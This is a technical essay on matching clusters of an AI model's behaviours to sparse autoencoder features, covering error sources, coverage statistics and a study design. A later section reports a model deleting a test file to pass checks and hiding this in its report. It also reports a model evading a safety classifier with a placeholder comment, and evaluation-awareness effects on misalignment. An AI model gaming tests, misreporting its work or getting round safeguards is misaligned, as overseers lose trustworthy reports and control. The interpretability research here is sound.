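Li removed one feature at a time in five pairs of public SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In 74 to 89% of cases, the removal changed which features were active at the next layer. In those cases, the features that appeared or disappeared accounted for 73 to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size. In the main pair, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the active features again reduced the error to 0.121.

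The problem seems to come mostly from the hard cutoff. With a pair of SAEs that used ReLU, where a feature's strength grows gradually from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. A provider using attribution graphs may therefore do better with a dictionary that has no fixed number of active features, though one pair in one small model is limited evidence.

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted feature strengths back into the model and measured how well they reproduced an intervention's effect on verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for assuming no effect. When one feature replaces another, the reconstructed activation changes more than the real one, and in the real model a change in the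 SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. The test kept that error at its old value, so the excess remained. In TopK SAEs, a new feature that appears after an intervention can therefore partly reflect how the dictionary divides up an activation that has barely changed.

Li also compared graphs from SAEs trained with different random starting points. Combinations of features from a second SAE could recover 85% of a graph from the first (again measured by squared size) when all the second SAE's features were available, but only 47% when limited to its active features. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered almost three quarters of the loss. Two providers with the same model and the same abandoned session could therefore draw noticeably different graphs and name different features, although most of the missing structure would be just below the cutoff.

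### A match rate for 510 clusters

None of these studies reports what share of a list of clusters has matching features. But in *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, an even smaller model, and matched 259 of them (50.8%) to SAE features.

These clusters group single tokens in context by how the model responds to them. The researchers let the trained weights vary slightly at random and recorded how the behaviour of each part of the model varied together with its loss on a given token. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, the result is the susceptibility

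$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\phi_C$ is a quantity that depends on that component, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the average loss. Pythia-14M has 32 such components, so each token gets a list of 32 numbers. The researchers computed these lists for 780,000 tokens from the Pile, linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. One cluster contains words such as "will" and "must" after a subject, another contains the minutes in a time of day, and several contain opening brackets with different uses.

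To match the clusters, they took up to 30 examples from each and ran a window of about 60 tokens around the target token through Pythia-70M, which has public SAEs. A feature counted as unusually active on the target if its strength there was at least 0.1 and also reached the 90th percentile of its own strengths in that window. For each cluster $\mathcal{C}$ they calculated

$$\text{ActFreq}_i(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\text{examples in which feature } i \text{ is unusually active on the target}}{\text{all examples tested}}$$

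and called the feature a match if this was at least 0.8. They searched three middle layers with 32,768 features each, starting with the features that were strongest on the targets. In the terms used for the abandoned sessions, the rule asks for a recall of 80% and reaches grade one. The researchers used the same examples to choose a feature and to test it, and they didn't intervene on any.

Luck is unlikely to explain many of the matches, since a feature that was unusually active on a random tenth of tokens would almost never reach 24 out of 30. A bigger concern is that a feature may match a cluster because it responds to something more general. The researchers checked this by testing each matched feature on 20 other clusters chosen at random, and most features were unusually active in under 5% of the examples from those clusters. But at least five of the 510 clusters consist of opening brackets,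 some in mathematical functions and others in multiple-choice questions. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match all five. About 85% of the time, the 20 random clusters would include none of the other four, so the check would usually miss the problem. A stricter check would compare each cluster with others that share its token, just as the abandoned sessions need comparing with other sessions that have failing tests.

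The clusters also come from Pythia-14M, while the features come from Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues used the larger model because Pythia-14M had no public SAEs, and they showed that the clusters remain fairly coherent in larger Pythia models. They also found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M, and matching those to the features would have kept the comparison within one model. Their approach instead resembles using a reader model.

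Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the 50.8%. Their method puts each token in one cluster, but several SAE features can be active on that token, so a feature may describe a different pattern in it. The data also contain no conversations with a deployed assistant, as both models were trained only to continue text from the Pile. A cluster of single tokens can at best correspond to a small part of a behaviour such as refusing a request or giving up on a task.

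## What a mismatch can mean

The match rate of 50.8% for Pythia-14M leaves 251 clusters without a matching feature. The dictionary may lack the right features for some of them, the search may have missed features that the dictionary contains, and some of the clusters may not be real patterns. A provider with a similar result has to work out which of these explanations apply before it can fix the problem or estimate how much of its model's behaviour the dictionary explains.

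### Five ways to mismatch

A list of behaviour clusters and a dictionary can fail to line up in five ways:

- A cluster has no feature: nothing in the dictionary passes the test for "abandons a task after repeated errors".
- A feature has no cluster: it fires in the logs, but no behaviour on the list corresponds to it.
- A cluster spreads over many features, each of which covers only a few of its sessions.
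- Several clusters share one feature, which can't tell them apart.
- A match is spurious: the feature passes the test for some reason other than the behaviour, as the error-message feature did with its lift of 8.3.

A larger dictionary can split a feature that matches a behaviour cluster into narrower features that each fail to match it. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven narrower ones in the largest. If a feature for giving up split evenly into eleven, each would fire in about 9% of the abandoned sessions, and a test that requires 80% recall would reject them all. The match rate would fall even though the dictionary had become more detailed. Features that split tend to have similar directions, so the provider can group neighbouring features and test each group as a single feature.

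A feature shared by several clusters instead raises the match rate, as the "provocative" feature would if it matched two behaviours. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs to functions, so it could match several clusters of coding errors. It would help to report both the number of matched clusters and the number of different features they match.

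### Rare behaviours and small dictionaries

When a cluster has no matching feature, the simplest explanation is that the behaviour was too rare in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues studied this with families of concepts whose members they could list. They gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what activates each one. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.

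They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Concepts that appeared more often in text resembling the SAE's training data were more likely to have a feature. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of one was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of working features}}$$

in all three dictionaries. For the largest, with about 12 million working features, this is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

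Suppose the provider's conversations average 20,000 tokens and the assistant gives up in 2% of them. It then gives up about once per million tokens, so an SAE trained on these logs would need roughly a million working features. But if similar logs make up only a thousandth of the SAE's training text, and the behaviour appears nowhere else in it, the estimate rises to a billion. These figures are very rough, because the rule comes from concepts with one-word names and may not hold for behaviours.

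The provider can first check whether its unmatched clusters are mostly the rare ones. If so, it can train a larger SAE on the same text and see whether the missing features appear. Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

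### Training on the wrong text

The same estimate suggests that changing the training text could take much less compute than building a dictionary a thousand times larger. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their existing SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was general text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's own replies.

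The researchers compared how well SAE features and a linear probe recognised harmful requests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in the raw activations from labelled examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreak text, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only, for instance, how many words it had. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

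The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier limited to one SAE feature failed to fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of this gap. Training a new SAE on chat data alone worked about as well, and adding the harmful-request prompts made no significant difference.

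The wrong training text was therefore only part of the problem. A provider can run the same test by training its dictionary further on transcripts from its own model, keeping the dictionary the same size, and then repeating the search for unmatched clusters.

### Wrong layer, spread-out causes and reconstruction error

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On the new prompts it did significantly worse than the probe on the raw activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded some of the relevant information. A provider can use a set of such probes to separate several explanations for an unmatched cluster:

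| Probe on raw activations | Probe on reconstructions | Classifier on a few features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only at other layers | Fails | Fails | The SAE reads the wrong layer |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The information is in the reconstruction error |
| Works | Works | Fails | The cause spreads over many features |
| Works | Works | Works | The search overlooked a usable match |
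| Fails at every layer | Fails | Fails | The behaviour has no simple direction, or the cluster is not real |

Like features, the probes need testing against other sessions with failing tests. They can also learn accidental differences between sets of examples. Using SAE features, Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison.

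Even a probe that works does not prove that the model has one concept for the behaviour. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma may represent harmful intent as a concept that the SAE failed to learn, or it may have no such concept, in which case the probe combines many others and the SAE is working as intended. Sam Marks, who had worked on the sparse feature circuits, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. He argued that a classifier using a few features from even a perfect SAE might not outperform an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse results, but that such a large gap implies the SAEs didn't find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs are poor.

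Marks's objection is convincing on completeness, but the provider has no compact match under either reading. The disagreement matters more for what the provider should do next. A better SAE would help if the model has a concept of giving up that the current SAE missed. If the model has no such concept, the provider should instead look for separate causes within the cluster.

### Wrong labels and features that fail to fire

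The dictionary may contain the right feature under a misleading label. Ranking features by strength would still find it, because the ranking ignores labels. If a feature with an odd label ranks near the top, the provider can write a new label from the abandoned sessions and test it on other sessions.

A feature with an accurate label may still be inactive in many of the texts that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 were active in at most half of the new passages,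 and 23 in at most a fifth.

Flaws in the new passages did not cause the mismatch. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

Most of the interpretable features did well on sensitivity, so low sensitivity probably explains only a minority of missing matches. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and features that needed a longer context to fire, which removed almost four fifths of the sample. Features for behaviours could easily be among those excluded.

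An insensitive feature that fires on only half of the relevant passages will still fire at least once in about 97% of sessions containing five such passages, provided its failures are independent. Often they aren't independent. In feature absorption, for example, a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does, so a "mathematics" feature may miss every passage about algebra. A feature for giving up might be inactive in every session about database errors because a narrower feature fires instead. Testing the general feature together with its narrower neighbours would reveal this.

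Tian and colleagues also found that, across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity falls as the SAE gets wider. Widening an SAE can therefore add features for rare behaviours while making existing features less reliable.

If a search by strength finds nothing and a probe fails at every layer, the provider should try another pooling rule, then check whether rerunning the clustering produces the same cluster.

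### The missing grader feature

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two interpretability methods giving conflicting results on a single training transcript. One transcript is not a behaviour cluster, but the question of whether a feature is missing is the same.

The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file isn't the same as modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. It wrote nothing about being graded.

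Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe in words what an activation represents. On about 10% of the transcript's tokens, it described the model as thinking about a grader. Just after the deletion, its descriptions mentioned worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". SAE features partly supported these descriptions. One for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, and others suggested that the model represented its action as possibly illegal or harmful. But the researchers found no SAE feature for graders.

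Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer because its output mentioned grading on so many tokens. Anthropic suspects the error was in the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the feature. This is plausible if thoughts about graders were rare in the SAE's training text.

The rival explanation is that the verbalizer made up the grader. Anthropic acknowledges that its verbalizers can make up details, but it treats a concept that recurs across tokens as solid evidence. Recurrence rules out random errors, but not errors with a common source. In this transcript, the system prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. If many activations contain information from that sentence, a verbalizer could infer a grader from each of them, and all the mentions would have the same source.

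Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found related problems in two other verbalization methods, LIT and Patchscopes. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both the model under study and the verbalizer, and asked questions such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also scored 64% when given the text without any activations.

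The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. When the reconstruction used the activation of a single token, which is also what Anthropic's verbalizer receives, this approach matched Patchscopes on half of the tasks. When the verbalizer had learned facts that the studied model hadn't, it often used those facts in its answers. Anthropic trained its verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the two models have probably learned much the same things, and it is hard to tell which model a description's content comes from.

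These results make invention a serious possibility, but Li and colleagues did not test Anthropic's method. Anthropic probably used the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which was published a month after the system card. In that method, the verbalizer is trained together with a second model, the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training score measures how similar the rebuilt activation is to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). This rewards informative descriptions, but it may do little to remove an invented detail that the reconstructor has learned to ignore.

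Several experiments would help to decide between the two explanations:

- Give an ordinary copy of the model the transcript up to each token and ask what the assistant is thinking. If it mentions graders in the same places, the verbalizer may have inferred them from the text.
- Run the verbalizer on harmless sessions with the same system prompt. If it mentions graders on 10% of the tokens there too, the mentions have little to do with the deletion.
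- Remove the grader from a description and run the reconstructor again. If the rebuilt activation is just as close to the original, the mention of a grader probably carried no information.
- Find a direction for grader awareness from contrasting prompts, suppress it just before the deletion and let the model continue many times. If the deletion rate changes more than it does with random directions of equal size, the model probably does represent a grader, and this affects what it does.
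- Train a larger SAE. If a grader feature appears and fires on the tokens in question, Anthropic's explanation is probably right.

The suppression experiment would be the most informative, but Anthropic says it did not test whether the grader awareness affected the model's outputs. Even if suppression had no effect, the model could still have represented a grader. It could also represent one through a combination of features for tests, rules and punishment. The verbalizer's output would then be correct, and the SAE would not need a separate grader feature. For now, the case is weak evidence of a gap in the SAE's dictionary.

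### Matches that depend on one dictionary

A match can be an accident of how one SAE turned out. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the features by their encoder directions and separately by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

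For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of such features rose from 2.2% with 5 million activations to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Yet with 5 million activations, the reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. Weaker pairings could be meaningless. For example, one pair with medium similarity linked a feature for medical topics such as cancer to one for mathematical expressions and code.

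The comparison is between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how much two SAEs trained on the same data would differ. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learned substantially different features. But they also cite a finding that the unstable features carry little predictive information and lie in small groups of directions that do recur. A provider can therefore retrain its SAE and repeat the matching. It can accept a match if a feature or small group of features in the new dictionary fires in the same sessions, even if no single feature has the same direction as before.

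Unusual text is another source of spurious matches. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, and an SAE on its activations. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active at one layer. They saw a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B. Unusual inputs also often raised the SAE's reconstruction error.

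The researchers call the extra features spurious, although some might represent the typos or a real disturbance in the model. Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. In either case, a user who has seen a test fail five times may well type less carefully, and features that respond to typos would then be more common in the abandoned sessions. To check for this, the provider can correct the spelling in a sample of sessions and run them through the model again.

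Suresh and colleagues also define a score for how unusual an activation looks to the SAE:

$$E(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{e_{\text{med}}} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $e_{\text{med}}$ is the median reconstruction error on the training text, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which it fires. A feature that fires in 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength, and one that fires in half of them adds nothing. If an unmatched cluster scores much higher than the matched ones, the SAE was probably trained on text too different from the sessions in that cluster.

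### Why a match rate is not coverage

These errors work in both directions, since the search can miss real matches and accept false ones. Let $c$ be the true coverage, the share of clusters that some feature or small group of features in the dictionary really accounts for. Suppose the matching test finds a match for a share $s$ of those clusters, which is the sensitivity of the test, and a false match for a share $f$ of all the others. The expected match rate is then

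$$m = s\,c + f\,(1 - c)$$

and solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the provider has 200 clusters and finds matches for 100 of them, so that $m$ is 0.50. The coverage could be quite different depending on the test:

| | $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ | $s = 0.6$, $f = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
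| Clusters the dictionary accounts for | 114 | 150 |
| Of these, found by the test | 91 | 90 |
| Of these, missed | 23 | 60 |
| False matches among the other clusters | 9 | 10 |
| Coverage | 57% | 75% |

If the provider knew only that $s$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and $f$ between 0.1 and 0.2, coverage could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If it knew nothing about either, any coverage would be possible, because all 100 matches could be false, or the dictionary could account for every cluster and the test could have missed half of them. The correction is also unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together. With $s = 0.55$ and $f = 0.45$, raising the match rate from 50% to 52% would raise the estimated coverage from 50% to 70%.

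The provider can estimate $f$ by running its test on fake clusters. For example, it can pick 200 sessions with failing tests at random and look for a feature that matches them. The error-message feature would again have a lift of about 8.3, so a test that doesn't compare sessions on the same topic could have a very high false-match rate.

Estimating $s$ is harder because nobody knows which clusters really have features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes the same problem for SAEs in general, since there is no ground truth for the concepts that a language model uses. The provider could estimate $s$ by training behaviours into a copy of the model and counting how often its search finds the features behind them. But these features may be easier to find than those behind natural behaviours, which would make the estimate of $s$ too high and the corrected coverage too low.

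The formula also assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for every cluster. The test has fewer examples of rare behaviours, and their features are probably less reliable, so correcting common and rare clusters separately would be better. Clusters that are not real patterns should be removed first. If 40 of the 200 clusters were artefacts of the clustering, the 114 in the table would be 71% of the remaining 160.

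The interpretation of a match rate also depends on what the provider wants coverage to measure. If coverage measures this particular dictionary, then a dictionary that is too small or reads the wrong layer has lower coverage, and only search failures should lower $s$. If it measures what SAE features could explain in principle, those limits of the dictionary should lower $s$ too, and the same match rate would imply higher coverage.

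### Features without a cluster

Most features will have no behaviour cluster, even if both lists are good. If a census had 20,000 clusters and each matched ten features of its own, they would account for 200,000 features, less than 2% of the 12 million working ones in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the rest represent what the model is reading about, such as a bridge or a chemical element, and so belong with topics rather than behaviours. We therefore learn little from the share of unmatched features, and it makes more sense to ask why a particular feature has no cluster.

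A feature that never fires in ten million tokens may be unused capacity, or it may only be rare. A concept that appears on average once in 12 million tokens would be absent from a sample of that size about 43% of the time. The provider can run more of its logs through the SAE to check whether the feature ever fires. If it does, but changing its strength has no effect and a retrained SAE has no similar feature, it probably has little to do with the model's behaviour.

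A feature can also correspond to a behaviour too rare to form a cluster, especially if the census discards small groups to protect privacy. The provider can read the few conversations in which the feature is strongest. If the model behaves similarly across them, and does so less often in comparable conversations where the feature is inactive, the provider has found a behaviour missing from its list. It can then use the feature to search a much larger set of logs for more examples.

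Other features may represent internal states that never appear in the text. In another session described in the Mythos Preview system card, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag in a script. The model instead left a place for the flag, with a comment telling the user to add it when starting the script. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned none of them. According to the verbalizer, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but do not show that it considered this wrong. Someone reading only the comment might easily have classified the session as ordinary script configuration.

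Such states can affect several behaviours at once. In automated tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with awareness of being evaluated. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse, with smaller increases in following harmful system prompts and in deception. Suppressing random directions had weaker or statistically insignificant effects. A provider that suspects a feature has a similar role can suppress it in a sample of sessions from every cluster and record which behaviours become more or less common.

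## Building a full table of behaviours and features

A provider that runs these tests on every cluster and keeps the results together ends up with a crosswalk, a table that links behaviour clusters to features and records the kind and strength of each link. One cluster can have several features and one feature can serve several clusters, so the table needs a row for every link:

| Field | Contents | Example |
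|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Definition, the prompt and settings behind it, size | "Abandons a task after repeated errors", 200 of 10,000 sessions |
| Features | Number, layer and label of a feature or small group | Three neighbouring features for failed attempts |
| Measurement | Pooling rule and firing threshold | Maximum over the assistant's turn |
| Grade | Every grade passed or failed | Passed one and two, failed three |
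| Strength | Recall and lift within a topic, effects of interventions | Recall 0.6 and lift 3 among sessions with failing tests |
| Model | Version of the subject model, and of any reader model | The version that wrote the sessions |
| Dictionary | Version, training text and random seed | Second SAE, trained on coding logs |

Clusters without a match also need a row, with a note of the search that failed. Otherwise, anyone who calculates coverage later can't tell an unexplained behaviour from one that nobody looked into.

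The table should also mark features that hardly fired in the sample, because no search could have matched them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of general text through an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. They found that 15% of the features never fired with passages of 256 tokens, compared with 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the SAE's training.

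### A design for an open model

An outside group could use existing parts to build a table linking behaviours to features for an open model. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the following design is only an illustration, with round numbers chosen to show the scale. It uses Llama 3.3 70B and the public SAE with 65,536 features that Jiang and colleagues used to compare texts.

The group first gives Llama 200,000 opening messages from WildChat and saves its answers. It uses only the opening messages because GPT models wrote the answers in WildChat, and the users' later messages respond to those answers. Llama's answers to opening messages can't show whether it gives up after five failed tests, so the group also needs coding tasks in which Llama runs tests and sees the results.

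A language model then reads each answer without the user's message and writes ten text labels for it, much as in the Gemini project. The group embeds the two million labels and sorts them into 20,000 clusters, with about 100 answers in each. It clusters the users' messages separately to get a list of topics. The group must finalize both the clusters and the topics before anyone looks at a feature.

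Next, the group runs the messages and answers through Llama and pools each feature's strength over the answer only. One informal analysis suggests that including the user's tokens can hide differences between answers. The analyst compared 3,573 pairs of answers in which a version of Llama, trained to hide an objective, either concealed or admitted it. Some features differed clearly between concealing and admitting, but the difference disappeared when the analyst pooled over the whole conversation.

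The group looks for candidate features in one half of the data, keeps 20 per cluster, and tests only those on the other half. Everything one person wrote should go in the same half, and near-copies of a prompt should also be kept together. WildChat has many requests for Midjourney prompts, and if similar ones fell in both halves, the group would be confirming a feature on practically the same text it was found in.

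In the second half, the group compares only answers on the same topic. A standard statistic for this is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the comparisons from all topics:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

Topic $k$ has $n_k$ answers. The feature fires in $a_k$ of the answers in the cluster and doesn't fire in the other $b_k$. It fires in $c_k$ of the answers outside the cluster and doesn't fire in the other $d_k$. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. The error-message feature with a lift of 8.3 has an odds ratio of 89 when all 10,000 conversations are treated as one topic, but exactly 1 when those with failing tests are treated as a separate topic.

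Some clusters have no suitable comparison. For example, if every answer to a Portuguese message is in Portuguese, that topic has no answers outside the cluster to compare with. The group should list such clusters as topics and leave them out of the coverage figure.

To test for grade three, the group picks 200 matched clusters at random and changes the strength of their features in Llama. Testing three increases and three decreases per cluster, with 50 prompts per setting, takes 60,000 new answers, plus another 60,000 with random directions as a control. If the behaviour changes as predicted in 60 of the 200 clusters, an estimated 30% of matched clusters reach grade three, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 37%. This estimate is only valid if the group doesn't favour the most promising links when choosing clusters.

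The group can then report coverage at grades two and three. With 20,000 clusters, sampling error in the match rate is only about one percentage point, and most of the uncertainty comes from false and missed matches.

Labelling the whole dictionary would cost only about $13, at the rate of $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues estimate. But they wrote their labels from snippets of 32 tokens, and they expect such labels to be poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts. Many features for behaviours may depend on longer contexts, which is another reason to match by feature strength.

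### How many matches luck would produce

With 20,000 clusters and 65,536 features, there are 1.31 billion possible pairs. If a test wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in 1,000, about 1.3 million pairs will pass by chance. That is about 66 per cluster, so the match rate would be 100% even if no feature were related to any behaviour.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at 5%, a pair would need a p-value below $3.8 \times 10^{-11}$. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the cluster and the feature are unrelated. A feature that fires in 10% of all answers could reach this threshold only in a cluster of at least 11 answers, and in a cluster of 11 it would have to fire in every one.

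Shortlisting reduces the number of final tests to 400,000 and raises the threshold to $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. The same feature then needs seven answers in the second half of the data, so the cluster needs about 14 in total. Splitting the data therefore doesn't help with the smallest clusters. Its main benefit is an unbiased measure of strength, because the group didn't choose the feature for its performance on the second half.

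Most researchers with this many tests accept some errors and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ pairs. Suppose the chosen rate, $q$, is 10% and the group accepts 20,000 of its 400,000 candidate links. Up to about 2,000 of these would be false. If each fell in a different cluster with no real match, they would add ten percentage points to coverage, so a low error rate among links doesn't guarantee a low error rate among clusters. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for controlling errors at several levels at once. The group could use it to test first whether a cluster has any match and then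 which features are responsible.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies another method of controlling false discoveries to SAE features. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the behaviour. It keeps a feature only if the feature contributes sufficiently more than its knockoff to a model that predicts the behaviour. Of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, it kept 129 as linked to whether a film review was positive or negative, at a false discovery rate of 10%.

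Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise. Calling the rest noise goes too far, because a feature can miss the cutoff through lack of data. Passing is also only evidence of an association. For a crosswalk, choosing the 512 most active features out of 32,768 would discard most features for rare behaviours before the test begins. The guarantee also assumes that feature strengths are roughly bell-shaped, although most of them are zero.

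Shuffled clusters are a simpler check. The group randomly swaps cluster memberships among answers on the same topic and of similar length, then reruns the whole matching procedure. Like the fake clusters described earlier, shuffled clusters give an estimate of the false-match rate $f$, without assuming anything about how features are distributed.

But shuffling the clusters only tests whether a match is due to chance. A match that reflects a superficial property of the text will also disappear when the group shuffles the clusters, so it will pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives, and warns that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The group could therefore train another SAE on a copy of Llama with random weights and run the same search. The activations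 of such a network still depend on the words in its input, so features that match a cluster there are probably detecting vocabulary.

### Using hierarchies on both sides

Testing families of clusters and features before individual pairs reduces the number of tests. Suppose the researchers sort the 20,000 clusters into 200 families and the features into 1,000. They first test the 200,000 pairs of families. If 1% pass and they test only the individual pairs within those, they have about 13 million left to test, a hundredth of the original number.

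Families also help to detect weak links, such as those to a feature that has split into several narrower ones. Biologists have the same problem when they compare thousands of genes with thousands of other measurements from the same samples. Ghazi, Sucipto and colleagues developed a method for this called HAllA in *High-sensitivity pattern discovery in large, paired multiomic datasets* (2022). It builds a hierarchy for each set of measurements, starts with the largest blocks and keeps dividing them until most pairs in a block are significant (by default, at least about four fifths).

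In simulations, HAllA detected 7 to 11% more of the true associations on average than testing every pair separately, while keeping false discoveries below the target. It also produces a shorter list by combining significant pairs into blocks. In data from 40 mice, 225 gene-fat pairs formed 109 blocks. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* applies HAllA to gut microbes and metabolites, where 2,355 pairs formed 1,121 blocks.

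A crosswalk would be far larger than these datasets, as the main simulations had only 200 features and 50 samples. HAllA starts by calculating an association for every pair, so it wouldn't save the group any computation at that stage. A block is also less specific than a link. For example, matching "handles coding errors badly" to a family of features about failure doesn't show which feature, if any, corresponds to giving up.

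### What only a provider can do

The open-model design avoids the main obstacle, access. Only a provider has both the real conversations and the activations of the model that wrote them. Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons providers rarely share usage data, including users' privacy and the risk of revealing their customer base to competitors. A provider could run the matching itself and publish only the table, but that table might still leave out important users. The Clio results exclude business customers and everyone who uses the model through its API, a group that probably includes most users of a coding assistant built by another company.

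Publishing the table raises privacy problems. Clio's size thresholds remove rare clusters, which may include some of the most harmful behaviours. The features can also reveal private details. For example, one might respond to the name of a small firm, and the table might link it to a cluster of complaints. The provider should at least publish how many clusters it removed. If it hides 3,000 of 20,000 clusters and finds matches for 60% of the rest, coverage of the full list is between 51% and 66%, depending on how many of the hidden clusters have matches.

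Storage is a smaller obstacle than it looks because the activations don't always have to be kept. One activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes. If the group's 200,000 answers average 300 tokens, their activations take up about one terabyte per layer. A provider with 2.6 billion replies a day of 200 tokens each would need about 8.5 petabytes a day for a single layer. But the group can discard the activations once it has pooled the feature strengths, which take up about 26 gigabytes. A provider that keeps the old model can also store just the text and recompute the activations later.

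New model versions are harder to handle because each one needs a new dictionary. Training a dictionary for a small model takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single GPU. Matching the new features to the old ones is more difficult than the training.

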